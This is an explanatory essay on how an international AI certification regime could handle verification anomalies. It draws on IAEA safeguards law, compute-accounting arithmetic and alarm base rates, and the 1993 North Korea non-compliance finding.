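# From a verification anomaly to deterrent action under an AI certification regime

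## Certification, nuclear safeguards and AI deterrence: the background

In proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence, certification means a standing judgement by an agreed body that a declared AI project stays within agreed limits, so that other states need not treat it as a threat. The state running the project declares where its data centres are, how many chips they hold and what work the chips do. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they can measure. No such regime exists as of December 2026. The closest precedent is nuclear inspection, which has gone on for more than half a century and has produced several long disputes over unexplained findings.

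An anomaly is an observation that differs from what a declaration would lead inspectors to expect. Suppose a government declares that a data centre draws 60 megawatts and only answers users' queries, but the inspectors' meter records 75 megawatts for nine nights running. The cause could be a badly calibrated meter, a new cooling plant that somebody forgot to declare, or a large training run that was deliberately hidden. If the first round of questions doesn't explain the mismatch, it becomes an unresolved discrepancy. The inspectors can ask for the maintenance logs and return with a second meter, but that takes time, and a rival government reading the same report has to decide whether to wait. If it waits and the training run was real, the other side may be weeks closer to a system that both had promised not to build. If it acts and the meter was faulty, it has attacked a project that was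 keeping the rules, and every other party to the agreement will see that certification did not protect that project.

Certification can end either because inspectors find a violation or because they can no longer tell whether there is one. Nuclear law treats these cases differently.

### Why a rival might attack an AI project

The best-known statement of the deterrent threat is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that a state hurrying to build it may lose control of the system, which endangers everyone, or keep control and hold a tool that could threaten the survival of its peers. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, and they can do so with covert operations that degrade a training run, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical strikes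 on data centres. Knowing this, no power should dare to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and hold that it already describes the position of the leading AI states. Critics doubt that the sabotage would be so easy or the deterrence so stable.

Even if the argument is accepted, it leaves a practical problem. Under nuclear deterrence, states retaliate against an attack, which is hard to miss, whereas under MAIM they retaliate against a "destabilizing" project, whose purpose can't be seen from outside. A satellite can show the buildings and power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a commercial product or a system meant to give one government a lasting military lead. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem. They count defining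 escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked" parts of deterrence, meaning open-ended problems that no technical fix will solve. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders and transparency into data centres, among other measures.

Certification goes further than transparency because it adds a verdict on whether a project is within agreed bounds. Its rationale is that a threat of sabotage works only if restraint makes a state safer. A government that expects rivals to sabotage its data centres whatever it builds in them has no reason to accept limits and a strong reason to hide what it is doing. If an agreed body can say that a particular project is within bounds, rivals can aim their threats at the projects that are not, and the state that cooperated benefits. States would still spy on each other, but a rival with no evidence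 of its own against a certified project would be expected by default to leave it alone. The term "deterrent action", which covers anything from sanctions to sabotage or military force, would apply only after a project had lost its certification.

That makes the loss of certification dangerous, and raises the question of who can declare it and on what evidence. The nuclear system has written rules for both.

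### Inspectors, Director General, Board and Security Council

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. Every other party promises never to acquire any and accepts checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each non-nuclear state signs its own safeguards agreement with the agency, and nearly all of these agreements follow a standard text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors then weigh and sample it, seal containers, review camera footage and compare the results with the state's records.

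Nuclear inspectors look for "diversion". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a study of the system's key terms, takes this to mean the use of nuclear material for a forbidden purpose, and stresses that the duty covers undeclared material as well as declared. Otherwise a state could escape the ban on weapons by leaving material off its list. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same loophole.

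A suspicion passes through four bodies on the way from a puzzling sample to a coercive measure. The first is the inspectors, who are technical staff. The second is the Director General, who runs the agency's secretariat, employs the inspectors and signs the reports. The third is the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states. Their representatives take instructions from their capitals, so a decision by the Board is a decision by governments. The fourth is the UN Security Council, which has fifteen members, five of them with vetoes, and is the only one of the four bodies that can impose sanctions on a state or authorise force against it. Most proposals for AI have to decide which of these jobs to keep separate.

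### Article XII.C: what happens when inspectors find a breach

The IAEA's founding Statute sets out the reporting chain in Article XII, paragraph C. It goes like this:

1. Inspectors determine whether the state is complying with its agreement, and report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board calls on the state to "remedy forthwith any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred".
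4. The Board reports the non-compliance to the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and call for the return of material and equipment. The agency may also suspend the state's rights as a member.

The last step shows how little the agency can do by itself. A state that receives no useful assistance loses almost nothing when the agency withdraws it, so the report to the Security Council matters most. The Statute does not specify how the Council should respond, and the Council may impose sanctions, issue a statement or fail to agree on anything.

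Article XII.C of the Statute gives inspectors the job of determining compliance, but the Board has to act only on non-compliance that it "finds" itself. The governments on the Board therefore judge compliance a second time, after the technical staff. Once the Board has made its finding, the Statute says that it "shall" report to the Council, and makes no exceptions. But the Statute sets no deadline, so the report, usually called a referral, can come months after the finding.

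The threshold for finding non-compliance is also meant to be high. International law has no general definition of non-compliance, but Carlson argues that in the Statute it must mean a material breach, the violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose, because minor errors such as a late form or an arithmetic mistake would not warrant referral to a body responsible for international peace and security.

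### Paragraphs 18 and 19: what happens when they cannot tell

Proof of that kind is rare, because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a bomb. The governments that negotiated INFCIRC/153 knew this and put two provisions into the standard agreement for cases where the facts stay unclear.

Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides, based on a report from the Director General, that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, it can call on the state to take that action without delay. In practice, this would mean opening a site or handing over records. The Board can make this demand without accusing the state of anything, and the state cannot put it off by starting the agreement's procedure for settling disputes.

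Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state under Article XII.C if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons. The double negative is deliberate, and it means that nobody has to show that diversion took place. According to the American record of the negotiations, which Carlson uses as a guide, the point was to let the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". In return, the Board must take account of how much assurance the safeguards already applied have provided, and must give the state every reasonable opportunity to supply the missing reassurance.

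The Board must report a breach it has found, but it may choose whether to report a doubt it cannot resolve. Whether to make such referrals mandatory or optional would be one of the first things to settle in an AI regime. If every unresolved discrepancy were referred automatically, many cases caused by faulty meters would reach the top of the system. If referral were fully discretionary, a state with powerful allies could leave questions unanswered for years.

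Another passage of the same document refers to detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and Carlson takes this to mean that the agency need not meet an unattainable standard of proof. But he does not think ignorance is sufficient. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so he thinks the Board needs enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not, and that the agency must first seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers. This is sensible, but it fits a little awkwardly with paragraph 19. If a locked door keeps inspectors out, for example, the agency may be unable to verify that nothing is missing and still think it more likely than not that nothing is. The Board could report such a state under the wording of paragraph 19, but perhaps not if it had to apply the balance of probabilities.

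The agency has never settled on definitions of "diversion" and "non-compliance", which Carlson finds surprising given how serious the consequences are. He grants that this vagueness leaves the Board free to deal with complicated cases, but thinks it also puts the credibility of safeguards at risk.

The Board has seldom used these powers. By 2022 it had reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The first case dates from 1991 and the last from 2011. Carlson lists Iran under 2006, when it was reported to the Council, although the Board had made its finding in 2005.

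### What exists for AI

AI has no equivalent of any of the four bodies. It has no international inspectorate, no standard agreement for an inspectorate to apply and no board to receive its reports. The United States and China, whose projects such a regime would mainly have to cover, have, however, begun to talk about AI.

The United States and China began their dialogue on AI within their trade talks. On 24 September 2026 a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the two countries' economic teams had just held a first dialogue on AI, as Qin (2026) reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Two days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced more formal arrangements. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, listed two: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel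 for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two arrangements but used "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other.

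In the middle of November, public statements still did not say who would staff the U.S.-China channel or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, partly filled the gap. It named a common grading of AI risks as a likely topic for the November round, along with rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should follow if a government fails to report them.

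Even with such rules, the channel would serve a different purpose from certification. By the American account, each government would use it to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. It therefore depends on the state with the problem choosing to disclose it, whereas an inspector's finding is most useful when that state would rather not. Washington has also ruled out anything more ambitious for now. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

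It is uncertain whether the November round took place. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still looking forward to a dialogue in Shenzhen at which the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, a caption in Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date for the next round. No public report of the round, or any decision from it, had appeared by 5 December, though officials could have met without announcing it.

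The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. The agreement Bessent described concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit what either country may train, so it would give an inspector nothing to measure.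 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

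## What counts as an anomaly, and how likely it is to be a violation

The data centre's power draw of 75 megawatts, against a declared 60, is so far only an anomaly. An agreement needs separate terms for what inspectors have noticed, what they have failed to explain and what they have proved.

### Anomaly, discrepancy, inability to verify, non-compliance, forbidden project

The extra 15 megawatts are an anomaly, and they become an unresolved discrepancy if the operator's answers fail to account for them. Inability to verify does not require a mismatch. For example, if the power readings are normal but a storage failure has wiped three weeks of the operator's logs, inspectors cannot confirm the declaration even though nothing contradicts it. Nuclear inspectors often face this problem. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, published by Nuclear Engineering International, reports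 that the IAEA concluded for 2024 that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether the states had any undeclared material. That was not a finding that any of the 61 had broken its agreement.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines non-compliance as "a violation by a State of its obligations under its safeguards agreement". Taken literally, that covers submitting a form late. Carlson reads the IAEA Statute much more narrowly, counting only a material breach. The glossary can't settle which reading is right, because the agency gives it no legal status. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by defining minor and material breaches separately.

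A forbidden project is what the agreement exists to prevent, such as a bomb or a training run above the permitted size. A ministry can break the agreement without running one, for example by leaving a small data centre off its list to save paperwork. It is also possible that a well-hidden forbidden training run will produce no anomaly to investigate.

Refused access is harder to classify, because it leaves inspectors unable to verify and may also be a breach in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's large AI projects, suggests that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. It adds that other states could presume a substantive violation as well, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption may often be right, but a government may also refuse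 access to protect a trade secret, so the treaty should make clear whether inspectors have established a procedural violation or a substantive one.

The IAEA treats an "anomaly" as more serious than a "discrepancy". This roughly reverses everyday English, in which an anomaly comes first and a discrepancy is what remains after questions. For the IAEA, a discrepancy is an inconsistency in an operator's records, or between those records and what inspectors saw. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or one that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. The IAEA glossary's examples include refused access, tampering with the agency's equipment, and a question that follow-up has failed to resolve. The everyday order suits AI better, since the first sign of trouble would often be an odd meter reading rather than an error in the books. But negotiators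 would have to define "anomaly" in the text, because a delegation trained in nuclear safeguards would take it to mean something serious.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have a standard sum for finding out whether anything is missing. For one area of a plant, over one accounting period, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

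If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, its records should show 320 kg left. If the staff weigh and sample everything at the end of the year and find 317 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether 3 kg matters depends first on the form of the material. At a reactor, the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, so the amount unaccounted for should be exactly zero. Any other result points to a bookkeeping mistake or a missing assembly, and someone should investigate. At a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the IAEA expects a result other than zero. Every quantity in the calculation comes from scales, samples and chemical analysis, each with its own error, and the errors don't cancel exactly. In some years they make the result negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

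Inspectors therefore compare the result with its standard deviation, the typical size of the combined measurement error. The agency expects this to be 0.2% of the material handled at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a reprocessing plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium in a period, the standard deviation is 8 kg. That is also the agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. If inspectors raise an alarm at two standard deviations, or 16 kg, an operator who removes 8 kg has about a one-in-six chance of setting it off.

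The glossary calls this trick "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The operator takes the material, reports the shortfall accurately and relies on measurement error to explain it. Inspectors use cameras and seals partly because the material balance alone can't detect this.

"Unaccounted for" describes the remainder in a calculation, which may consist entirely of error. The phrase is unfortunate because it suggests that something is missing. The difference between a remainder and a hidden object has mattered in practice. A mismatch over plutonium started the North Korean dispute, and weapons that Iraq could not account for became a case for war.

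### Keeping the same accounts for AI

Some of this carries over directly to AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that a plant must submit. Krawec's counterpart is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", which would list a data centre's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no body has the power to demand such a report.

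Chips are like fuel assemblies in that inspectors can count them and the remainder should be zero. They would not even have to count them all. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D the number missing and β the acceptable risk of finding none of the gaps. If an operator has removed 1,000 chips from a hall of 50,000, inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one empty slot need to check only 115 slots at random. (An operator could fill the slots with dummies, so the inspectors would have to test the chips as well as look at them.)

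Computation is more like plutonium in solution, or worse, because it leaves nothing behind to weigh. Inspectors have to infer it. Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one, and arrived at four questions:

- Did the operator really run the jobs it declared?
- Do those jobs obey the rules?
- Did the declared chips also do undeclared work?
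- Does the state have large numbers of chips that it never declared?

An honest operator can still fail on the second question, for example by openly declaring a system it released without the required approval. The chip inventory is relevant to the fourth question. The third question is the closest parallel to material accounting. Baker and colleagues would answer it by "compute accounting", which means estimating the total work the chips did, subtracting the work that verified declarations explain, and seeing what is left.

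In one version, electricity meters show how many hours the chips were active. Inspectors rerun random parts of the declared jobs to confirm that they took place. They then multiply the active hours by the speed that a well-run chip should reach, and subtract the operations in the declared jobs. The right speed is hard to choose because a chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical peak that it spends on useful operations, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the quality of the software. Inspectors would have to assume a high figure, because otherwise an operator could claim that its chips were running badly and use the spare capacity in secret. An honest operator whose chips do run badly would then be unable to account for all its hours.

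Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such an operator reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. They acknowledge that this would be technology transfer, with political downsides. Washington would probably object to American experts tuning Chinese data centres, and Beijing to Chinese experts tuning American ones.

### Innocent and guilty causes

Each kind of evidence has its own ways of going wrong.

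| What inspectors find | Innocent causes | Guilty causes |
|---|---|---|
| Power above the declared level | Miscalibrated meter; new cooling plant; inefficient software | Undeclared training on declared chips |
| Logs that a rerun does not reproduce | Rounding differences; unrecorded random settings | Invented logs that cover for another job |
| Fewer chips than the inventory lists | Chips away for repair; duplicate serial numbers; scrapped units still on the books | Chips moved to a hidden site |
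| An employee's report of a violation | Partial view of a legitimate project; a grudge; hope of a reward | The employee saw a real violation |

Power is the easiest of these to measure but among the hardest to interpret. The electricity a chip uses per operation changes with the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. Throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. Chips also repeat some calculations on purpose during training, because recomputing a result can be quicker than fetching it from memory. Inspectors who estimate operations from power use will count these repeats, but an operator may list only the operations the model needed, so their figures can differ even if both are honest. A data centre may also run non-AI work, such as a scientific simulation, which a log designed for AI jobs may have no way to record.

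Logs are more promising because the parties can remove many of the innocent explanations in advance. A rerun of the same AI job may give a slightly different answer because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Baker and colleagues think exact reproduction is feasible when a finished model is answering queries, if the operator records its random settings, keeps the same batches of queries together and uses whole-number arithmetic throughout. If an agreement required those settings, a log that failed to reproduce would be much stronger evidence of a violation than it is today.

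A discrepancy in the chip count has the fewest innocent explanations of any anomaly, and they are the easiest to check. For example, if the missing chips are said to be out for repair, inspectors can confirm whether the repair shop has them. The harder problem is that even a perfect count shows only where the chips are, not what they computed.

Unlike other anomalies, whistleblower reports can describe intent. An engineer may know that managers ordered a second set of logs, which no meter would detect. But large AI companies compartmentalize their work, and someone who sees only one part may mistake an ordinary secret project for a forbidden one. Rewards for informants could also attract false allegations. Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that others can confirm independently. That reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't prevent sincere mistakes, and inspectors still have to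 decide what to do before the confirmation arrives.

### An unexplained 8%

Some invented numbers show how large an unexplained remainder could be. A declared data centre has 50,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 40% of a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the centre performs:

50,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.592 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations

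Verified declarations explain 92% of this. The remaining 8% comes to about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. The unexplained 8% is four times their limit and about as much as they estimate went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025.

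A rival government reading "four times the limit" would be alarmed, perhaps wrongly, because the same gap of 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations has several possible explanations. The operations may never have taken place. If the software was slightly less efficient than the inspectors assumed, so that the chips ran at 36.8% of their peak instead of 40%, the whole gap disappears. The chips may instead have used the operations to answer users' queries that the operator failed to log, which would be only a reporting breach. The operations could also have gone into five training runs of about 8 × 10²³ each. Each run would be below the ban but would have needed approval, so the state would be non-compliant without having trained a prohibited model. The centre broke the ban itself only if a single run used more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the gap.

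Statistics can help narrow the possibilities. If the typical error in the accounts is 5% of the month's work, an honest centre would show a gap of 8% or more by chance about one month in eighteen. If the typical error is 2%, chance would produce such a gap in only about three months in 100,000, and the inspectors can stop blaming random error. They can't yet blame the operator, because an over-optimistic assumption about efficiency would produce the same gap every month.

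The same numbers show a mismatch in scale between the two proposals. A run of 10²⁴ operations is only 1.9% of what this centre does in a month, slightly more than the time-of-day variation that Meta saw. All the centre's chips working together would finish it in about 14 hours. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for "large-scale" use, by which they mean thousands of chips over multiple months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months at this speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the treaty limit. It would therefore be difficult to enforce such a low limit at such a large site with this kind of compute accounting.

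Scher and colleagues propose other checks in addition to totals. Their inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and would start by checking whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Their proposal would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). At the speed assumed here, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but would pass the lower threshold of 10²² in 18 days.

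### How often an alarm is true

Suppose inspectors check each of 200 data centres once a month, which makes 2,400 checks a year. Their test raises a false alarm in 5% of checks where nothing is wrong and detects a real violation 90% of the time. Over the year there is one real violation.

The other 2,399 checks produce about 120 false alarms, and the violation adds 0.9 of an alarm on average. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 120), or about 0.7%.

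This surprises most people, because a test with 90% detection and 5% false alarms sounds reliable. But the 5% is the chance of an alarm when the operator is honest, while a government wants to know the chance that the operator is honest when there has been an alarm. That chance is over 99% here, because honest checks outnumber dishonest ones by more than two thousand to one. If the errors vary independently from month to month, nearly half of the honest data centres would set off at least one alarm in the year, and a regime that withdrew certification after a single alarm would soon have few certified projects left.

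More tests help a great deal if they are independent. If inspectors follow every alarm with a second test of the same quality that uses different evidence, they clear 95% of the innocent sites that raised one, leaving about six false alarms. The real violation has an 81% chance of failing both tests, so a site that has failed twice has about a 12% probability of being in violation. After a third failed test, that probability rises to about 71%.

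| Positive tests in a row | False alarms remaining | Chance that the real violation fails every test | Probability of guilt, independent tests | Probability of guilt if a tenth of false alarms have a lasting cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 6 | 81% | 12% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 73% | 71% | 6% |

If inspectors act only after three positives, they miss a real violation 27% of the time, as the middle of the table shows.

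They could use a stricter test instead. The IAEA sets its false-alarm rate in advance, generally at a low level such as 1%, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. A 1% rate would cut the false alarms in this example from 120 to 24. But with the same instruments, detection would also drop from 90% to about 73%, if measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, and a single alarm would still indicate a real violation only 3% of the time. Two strict positives in a row give a 69% probability of a violation, close to what three looser ones give, but a real violation would trigger both strict tests only about half the time. On these numbers, three looser tests are better than two strict ones.

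The most disputable part of the example is the assumption that there is a single violation. If good intelligence had already put the chance of cheating at a particular site at one in ten, a single alarm there would raise it to about two in three. For a government that already believed its rival was as likely as not to be cheating, the alarm would raise the chance to 95%. Two governments could therefore accept the same meter, reading and error rates and still reach opposite conclusions because they trusted each other to different degrees beforehand. Better instruments would narrow the gap between them, but the arithmetic doesn't determine what either government should have believed at the start, or how sure it must be before it acts.

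### Shared faults and violators who adapt

The last column of the table shows how fragile the 71% is. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that will trip every later test too, three positives leave the probability of guilt at only about 6%. An undeclared cooling plant is one such cause. It raises the reading on both the first meter and the replacement meter, it shows up in the electricity company's figures, and a satellite may pick up the extra heat. Inspectors could collect four positive results that all come from the same cooling plant.

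Repeating a measurement does not remove this kind of error. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes random error, which shrinks when inspectors average many measurements, from systematic error, which stays the same however many they take. To find a systematic error, inspectors have to test the instrument against a known standard or check a different kind of evidence, such as a shipping record, that a faulty meter would not affect. The IAEA routinely checks other evidence. According to Krawec, it compares what the state reports, what inspectors collect themselves, and what comes from outside, including open sources and other governments.

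Different streams of evidence can still share a source. An intelligence report and a whistleblower's complaint may both go back to the same disgruntled engineer, and the inspectors may never find out because the intelligence service protects its informants. Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification only "largely" independent. Someone therefore has to check where each piece of evidence came from before anyone multiplies probabilities.

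The calculation also treats the violator as passive, but a real one would study the tests. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will attack whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it, so the detection rate of the whole regime is roughly that of its weakest part. If compute accounting catches 90% of undeclared training at known sites but the search for hidden sites succeeds only 30% of the time, the violator builds a hidden site, and the regime's detection rate is 30%. A violator could also spread small violations across the parts, staying below the threshold at each. Baker and colleagues would counter that by setting the threshold for each check lower than the one for the whole agreement, perhaps at half.

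An operator could also keep the diversion within the measurement error, a tactic familiar from plutonium plants. At the invented data centre, with a typical error of 2% and a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator who diverts 2% of the month's work has only about a 26% chance of setting off the alarm, and 2% is just enough for a run above 10²⁴ operations. Nuclear inspectors deal with slow theft by adding up the remainders over several periods, since random errors tend to cancel while thefts accumulate. Over a year, this method would detect the diversion about 97% of the time, but by then the operator could have completed twelve forbidden runs. A constant error in the efficiency assumption would also accumulate, making an honest centre look worse every month.

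Some evasions would produce no mismatch. Baker and colleagues describe an example with two servers. The first server's power reading is consistent with either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, and the second's with either 200 units of job A or 100 units of job B. The operator reports 100 units of A on the first server and 100 units of B on the second, but secretly runs 200 units of B on the first and 200 units of A on the second. Both readings match the declaration, even though half the work is undeclared. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting any declaration if the same machines could plainly have done more work with the same power.

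Adaptation makes alarms less informative as well as rarer. If the violator in the example lowers its chance of detection from 90% to 26%, the honest sites still produce their 120 false alarms, so about one alarm in 460 is true.

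## Refused access as grounds for a finding: North Korea

A government can hide a violation by keeping inspectors out, which leaves them with a suspicion but no proof. A regime that may act only on proof gives every violator a reason to refuse access, but one that treats refusal as proof will sooner or later punish a government that was hiding something legal, such as an air-defence site. The IAEA faced this choice with North Korea in 1993, when its Board of Governors found the country in non-compliance without establishing that it had diverted any plutonium.

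### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Findlay (2015) recounts in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that it took more than six years, and that many governments assumed it was using the time to hide something. The agreement came into force on 10 April 1992. On 4 May the government submitted its first declaration, which included a nearly finished plant at the Yongbyon nuclear centre called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The plant was for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had run the plant only once, in 1990, on damaged fuel rods from a small experimental reactor.

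Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from separating it. The mix of isotopes in both depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when North Korea last purified the plutonium. Plutonium and waste from the same separation run should therefore agree with each other and with the reactor's records.

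Inconsistencies began to emerge at Yongbyon in July 1992, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The Director General, Hans Blix, explained them to the Security Council in April 1993, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). He compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match", because the composition of the waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium pointed to waste that it had not shown. The analyses also suggested several separation runs instead of one.

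The samples could not show how much plutonium was involved. It might have been a few grams, from an experiment somebody had left off the list, or kilograms, enough to matter for a bomb. Blix also told the Council that errors in first declarations were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up, as it had with some of North Korea's smaller errors.

### Two suspected waste sites

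The inspectors' best chance of determining how much plutonium had been separated was to find the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but by Blix's figures, separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Eight kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity, would leave 1,600 cubic metres, which is hard to hide and needs a purpose-built store.

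In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two sites that the agency suspected of holding waste. The officials concluded that one was unrelated to nuclear work, and the agency stopped investigating it. The other was a military-controlled building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Their hosts told them that it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment in it but nothing nuclear.

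But satellite photographs supplied by the United States, taken while the building was under construction, showed a lower storey that landscaping had since concealed. According to Findlay, they also showed a trench running from the laboratory to an underground tank. Images from autumn 1992 showed another site at Yongbyon being buried, with its road removed and trees and shrubs planted on top. The site's layout closely resembled that of a waste store the agency knew from Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad.

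Before making a formal request, Blix met the minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December and asked for an informal "visit" with sampling, which he thought would be less dramatic than a special inspection. Findlay reads this as giving North Korea the benefit of the doubt, since an isolated country might not have understood how safeguards worked. The minister did not refuse, but no visit followed. The approach was fair but slow. The formal request came seven months after the first inconsistencies, and the landscaping took place in between.

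The next step available was a special inspection, which Article 73 of North Korea's agreement allowed if the agency's information was "not adequate" for it to do its job. The agency had hardly used this power, and never at an undeclared site. In May 1992 it made a special inspection in Romania, whose new government had discovered that the Ceaușescu regime secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. But Romania had asked for that inspection and led the inspectors to the evidence, and the Board reported the matter to the Security Council only "for information purposes".

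Article 77 of the agreement also required inspectors to consult the state first and to obtain any extra access "in agreement with" it. A disagreement would go to the ordinary procedure for settling disputes, unless the Board decided that access was essential and urgent.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. He asked for operating and waste records and for permission to take samples at both the military building and the landscaped site. North Korea replied on 15 February that the sites were military, and offered to send experts to Vienna instead. The experts brought some useful data about the reactor but did not offer access. On 22 February the Board viewed the satellite images in closed session. Findlay notes that the Board had never been shown American intelligence before. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had reservations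 about ordering an inspection, but on 25 February the Board adopted resolution GOV/2636 without a vote. In it, the Board declared access to the information and the two sites "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month.

### The finding of 1 April 1993

North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors for the time being. The United States and South Korea had resumed an annual military exercise, Team Spirit, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". On 12 March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal takes effect after three months, and Blix pointed out that the safeguards agreement remained in force until then. The Board agreed with him on 18 March, again without a vote. Blix then warned Choi that without access he would have to report non-compliance at the end of the month. On 30 March Choi offered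 consultations on the agreement in general, but ruled out discussing the special inspection.

On 1 April the Board adopted GOV/2645 by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstaining. In it, the Board found that North Korea was "in non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement". It also found, based on the paragraph 19 wording in that agreement, that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board reported both findings to the Security Council.

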